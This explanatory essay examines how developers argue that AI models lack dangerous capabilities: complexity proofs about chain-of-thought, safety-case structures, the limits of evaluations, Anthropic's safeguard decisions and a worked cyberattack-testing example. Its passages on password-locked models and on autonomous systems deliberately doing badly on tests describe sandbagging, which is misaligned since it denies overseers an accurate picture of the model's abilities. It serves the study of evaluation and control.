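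A model that writes intermediate tokens runs through all its layers again for each one, and each run can use what the earlier runs produced. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for an input of *n* tokens:

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which probably excludes tracking a simple machine through a long series of changes |
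| About log *n* | Slightly more, but probably not whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| In proportion to *n* | Also anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one pass over the input |
| A power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The limits marked "probably" in the table depend on unproven conjectures that most computer scientists accept. The gains in the last two rows assume a slightly idealised transformer. They also show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may never find them.

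Requiring an immediate answer can severely limit what a model can do. In a task from *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a list of shuffles of five cards and gives the final order. There are 60 possible shuffles, and a guess is right 1.7% of the time. On long enough lists, no transformer that answers immediately can do noticeably better than guessing, regardless of its training. The team's small transformers solved lists of up to 128 shuffles when they wrote out their working, but fell to chance when the team erased that working before the final answer.

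Erasing the working also lowered the scores of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Nobody has proved a limit for those problems, so the result applies only to the models tested.

Such a proof is weak evidence about any particular test because it applies only to lists that are "long enough". The length at which a transformer can only guess depends on its size, and He and colleagues found that transformers with more layers could handle longer lists without writing out intermediate steps. A model could pass or fail a test with 20 shuffles without contradicting the theorem. The proof also doesn't cover a model that passes the list to a program. Nor does the theory rule out multiplication, which is in TC⁰, and Shen and colleagues' transformer multiplied 12-digit numbers directly.

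Proofs of how much reasoning a task requires are more directly useful to testers. For three tasks that models find hard to do without reasoning, *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) proves that the number of reasoning tokens has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. If a task needed one reasoning token per item, a model limited to 10,000 tokens would fail on a list of 20,000 items, however skilled it was.

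### Arguments that go beyond the proofs

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) makes a more ambitious claim, that transformers "could be inherently limited" at tasks that combine many steps. The team tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 multiplied two 3-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. Worked examples that showed the steps raised this to 92%, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The team also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples included the steps.

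The accompanying proof uses nothing specific to transformers. It assumes that each step goes wrong with probability *ε* and that, after a mistake, the next step returns to the right value with probability at most *c*. The chance *s*ₙ of being right after *n* steps then satisfies:

*s*ₙ ≤ (1 − *ε* − *c*) × *s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*

As *n* grows, this upper limit approaches *c*/(*c* + *ε*). If *ε* is 1% and *c* is 0.1%, it approaches about 9%. If the process can detect and correct its mistakes, so that *c* is 10%, it approaches about 91%.

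Dziri and colleagues think *c* is very small for their tasks. That is a reasonable assumption for a model that never checks its work, but a poor one for a reasoning model that rechecks its steps or a harness that tests each one. Dziri and colleagues also accept that transformers can in principle express all the tasks they studied.

The failures have since moved to larger numbers. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 multiplied two 4-digit numbers correctly only 4% of the time. The stronger models that Patil and colleagues tested in 2026 were right more than half the time up to 8 digits, although every model failed at 15. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it fits a falling error rate better than a fixed barrier.

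Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, base their argument on how much computation a model does in one run. If a prompt has *N* tokens and the model represents each one as a list of *d* numbers, one run takes about *N*² × *d* operations, whatever the question. A small Llama model always used 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt. Their theorem concerns tasks that take *n*³ steps or more, where *n* is less than *N*. They conclude that a model given such a task "will unavoidably hallucinate". The proof relies on a 1965 result that computers can solve more problems given more time.

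This doesn't establish the conclusion, for several reasons:

- A model runs once for every token it writes, so an answer of 1,000 tokens involves 1,000 runs. Merrill and Sabharwal's result implies that a transformer with enough written steps can solve any problem that takes *n*³ steps.
- The 1965 result shows that some problems need the extra time. It doesn't show that a faster method must fail on every input, or that a given task has no faster method.
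- The comparison doesn't rule out short problems. With a 1,000-token prompt and *d* = 4,000, one run takes 4 billion operations, while a task of *n*³ steps takes at most 1 billion.

Sikka and Sikka say only that "intuitively" they do not believe reasoning models escape the limit, and they leave a rigorous analysis for later. Their better argument is that real token budgets are too small for many complex tasks. That is true of some tasks, but testers and developers can change the budget.

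Sikka and Sikka also argue that a second model generally could not check the first one's answer, because checking would take at least as much computation as solving. This is false for matrix multiplication, one of their own examples. To test whether *C* is the product of two *n* × *n* grids of numbers, *A* and *B*, a program can multiply *C* by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the result with *A* × (*B* × the same column). This takes about 3*n*² multiplications instead of *n*³. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so 20 random columns catch nearly every error. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than a single model, and list systems that combine models with rigorous methods as a possible remedy.

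Experiments can also lead to overly broad conclusions. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested reasoning models on nine tasks, using prompts without worked examples, and found that accuracy collapsed as the tasks grew. It concludes that bigger token budgets, longer reasoning or larger models alone will not produce "scalable algorithmic competence". The tests are evidence about the models and prompts used, but a forecast about larger models needs evidence of how the task size at which accuracy collapses changes with model size.

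### How a safety case argues from inability

Developers have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone could prove what it cannot do. One method they have borrowed from other industries is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

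*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments that a developer could use. The developer can argue that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards (inability), that safeguards would prevent one (control), or that the model would not cause one even though it could (trustworthiness). The developer can also rely on the judgement of trusted AI advisers (deference).

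Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, apply the inability argument to cyberattacks. Combined with Clymer and colleagues' more general account, the argument goes as follows:

1. The developer lists ways in which someone could cause harm with the model and starts with those that need the least skill. In the template's example, the model raises a technical person without security expertise to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at attacking critical infrastructure. A model that cannot help with the easiest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones.
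2. Testers choose proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins that a model would have to manage before it could help with the real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. Trials with people of different skill levels show which scores would be worrying.
3. Testers try hard to make the model succeed, with better prompts, tools and fine-tuning on expert demonstrations. They stop only when further effort brings little improvement.
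4. The developer shows a margin of safety by testing easier versions of the tasks. A model that fails even those is further from danger than one that narrowly fails the full task.
5. The developer argues that the model will remain incapable for as long as people use it, although users may modify it or build better harnesses. If the parameters are secure, the developer can watch for such changes and withdraw the model.

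The testers also have to be about as good as attackers at finding ways to use the model. Goemans and colleagues list reasons to doubt that they will be. Commercial pressure could lead testers to choose tasks that the model fails, and a government might have better training data than the testers do. The template's main remedy is to set the score that counts as worrying low enough to allow for improvements that the testers missed.

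Fine-tuning is the most important evidence in step 3, but it can miss a skill, as experiments with password-locked models showed. Clymer and colleagues consider a failure after training on demonstrations stronger evidence of inability than a failure after reinforcement learning. Training on demonstrations can still miss a skill if the demonstrations use a method that doesn't suit the model or if there are too few of them.

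Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in the template as true or false, but suggest that developers attach probabilities. This would help because small doubts about individual claims add up. If an argument needs six independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all six are true is only 74%. If any of them is false, the argument no longer shows that the model is safe, although the model may still be safe. For comparison, Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe while a model is in use.

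They rate inability arguments as potentially strong but expect them to stop working as AI improves. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too, so its developer would need one of the other arguments.

### Can a test set an upper limit on what a model can do?

Some researchers think tests cannot support even a careful inability argument. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because nobody can tell whether the elicitation was the best possible. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one kind of software flaw in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With a new harness from the Naptime project, it exploited 71% with one attempt and 100% with several.

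They are less pessimistic about misuse by people, because testers don't have to find everything a model could do, only to do better than the people they are worried about. A developer's testers have an advantage because they can use a version that hasn't been trained to refuse and can fine-tune it. They lose most of this advantage if the developer publishes the model's parameters or somebody steals them.

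Barnett and Thiergart think the problem is harder with AI systems that act on their own, because such a system might use abilities that no tester had brought out, or deliberately do badly on the test. Fine-tuning on demonstrations cannot bring out a skill that no human can demonstrate. They also doubt that testers will always see warning signs, because a dangerous ability could appear at the same time as the simpler skills that were expected to precede it.

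Tests can set an upper limit on what some models can do. Clymer and colleagues use GPT-2 as an example of a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and its failures on easy tasks are good evidence for that. The GPT-4 Turbo result is different because the model had already succeeded 5% of the time. It is a good reason not to treat a low score as a safe margin, but it is weak evidence about models that fail much easier versions of a task. The two papers differ mainly on how large the margin has to be, and neither gives a number.

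### Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide which safeguards to apply to its new model, Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, including for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and requires stricter protections for models that reach them. The company must also apply the stricter protections if it has not yet determined that a model is "sufficiently far below" a threshold. It therefore needs evidence that a model lacks these capabilities before it can use the lighter protections.

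Anthropic said that it applied the stricter safety level, ASL-3, to Opus 4 without having determined whether the model needed it. The company called this a "precautionary and provisional action", as quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

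The new protections included programs that monitor prompts and replies and block a narrow class of weapons-related content, along with more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's parameters. Anthropic accepted that the monitoring would sometimes block legitimate questions. It said it might relax the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

For this threshold, the company had stopped arguing that Opus 4 lacked the capability and was relying on safeguards instead. The decision was not a finding that the model could help someone make a weapon. The company still had to rule out the need for even stricter protections, which meant arguing inability at a higher level.

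### Arguing inability when models pass the tests

By 2026, Claude models were passing many of the tests that Anthropic had used to look for dangerous skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers one model released with two levels of safeguards. The model scored 0.58 on a virology test on which experts had averaged 0.221. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable.

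Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. The company finds it hard to say with full confidence whether the model crosses this threshold, so it assumes it does and relies on safeguards, as it did with Opus 4.

Anthropic still concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model does not meet the higher threshold, which is the ability to replace the few leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Its reasons are that the model has few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and poor technical calibration, and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. Experts also rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists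 found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0, but nobody gave it a 4.

Another exercise makes this conclusion less secure. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert on language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams had a specialist in plant disease. Those two scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The result suggests that the model narrows the gap between generalists and specialists, but five teams are too few to show that it closes the gap.

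Naming a model's weaknesses is more useful than reporting an unexplained low score, because others can check whether each weakness remains in the next version. But it also makes the argument depend more on judgement. A small panel of experts chosen by the company that wants to release the model may not get its best performance, and this panel mostly used an earlier version that occasionally refused to help.

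Anthropic declined to draw firm conclusions from some of the automated tests. On a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of the model without refusal training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. It also plans to retire a test of whether the model can design DNA that evades suppliers' checks. The model met all the criteria for only one of ten targets, but Anthropic doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work.

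For automated AI research, the evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's own work. The company says that AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress and that the model is not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. METR's outside tests supported this. Evidence from the company's own work avoids the problem of saturated tests, but outsiders cannot easily check how fast its research is going.

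A developer can also argue by comparing a new model with one it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had already assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, which is the risk of harm from a model's own misbehaviour. This approach saves work but carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment. By September, after incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low".

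### A weak claim and a strong claim about one task

Suppose two teams test whether a model can find a flaw in an unfamiliar program and write a working attack. The first team's model fails every task, and the team reports that "language models cannot hack software". The second team's model also fails every task, but its report is much narrower: "In November, this snapshot could solve fewer than about 5% of tasks like these, even with tools and extra training." These invented details show what makes the second claim stronger:

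| Evidence | Weak claim | Strong claim | Mistake it helps to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 40 public tasks that nobody checked | 60 new tasks, with two dropped because experts could not solve them | Blaming the model for impossible tasks |
| Elicitation | One ordinary prompt | Several prompts, then fine-tuning on 300 expert solutions to similar tasks | Missing a skill that ordinary prompts don't bring out |
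| Attempts | One per task | 30 per task | Missing a skill that works one time in ten |
| Tools | None | Code execution, a debugger and web search | Testing a weaker system than an attacker would use |
| Version | Whatever the chat app provided | A named, current snapshot without refusal training | Mistaking a refusal or an old model for inability |
| Expiry date | None | Three months, or sooner if the model or its tools change | Repeating the claim after it has stopped being true |
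| Explanation | None | The step at which the model fails, confirmed by supplying that step | Failing to notice what would make the model succeed |

The 5% figure comes from applying the bound for zero successes to the 58 sound tasks, because the 1,740 attempts are not independent. If the model could solve a task 10% of the time, thirty attempts would produce at least one success about 96% of the time, so the figure covers tasks that the model could solve at least one time in ten. It is weaker evidence about rarer successes, which might still matter to a patient attacker.

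To explain the failures, the second team divides each task into stages. The model finds the flaw in 45 of the 58 programs but never turns one into a working attack. The team suspects that the model loses track of where the program stores its data. When an expert supplies that information, the model completes 30 of the 45 attacks. This is good evidence that the missing information caused many of the failures, and it suggests that a tool supplying it would make the model dangerous. The team should build such a tool and rerun the test before relying on the claim. For a few tasks, such as the card shuffles, a proof can explain the failure, but only when the model has to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

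These results also show that the margin of safety is thin, because with one piece of help the model can complete most of the attacks it had started. If the model had failed even on exercises that beginners solve in an hour, the team could reasonably have chosen a later expiry date. Three months is not overly cautious for a leading model, because Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and was reporting scores for Fable 5.2 by November.
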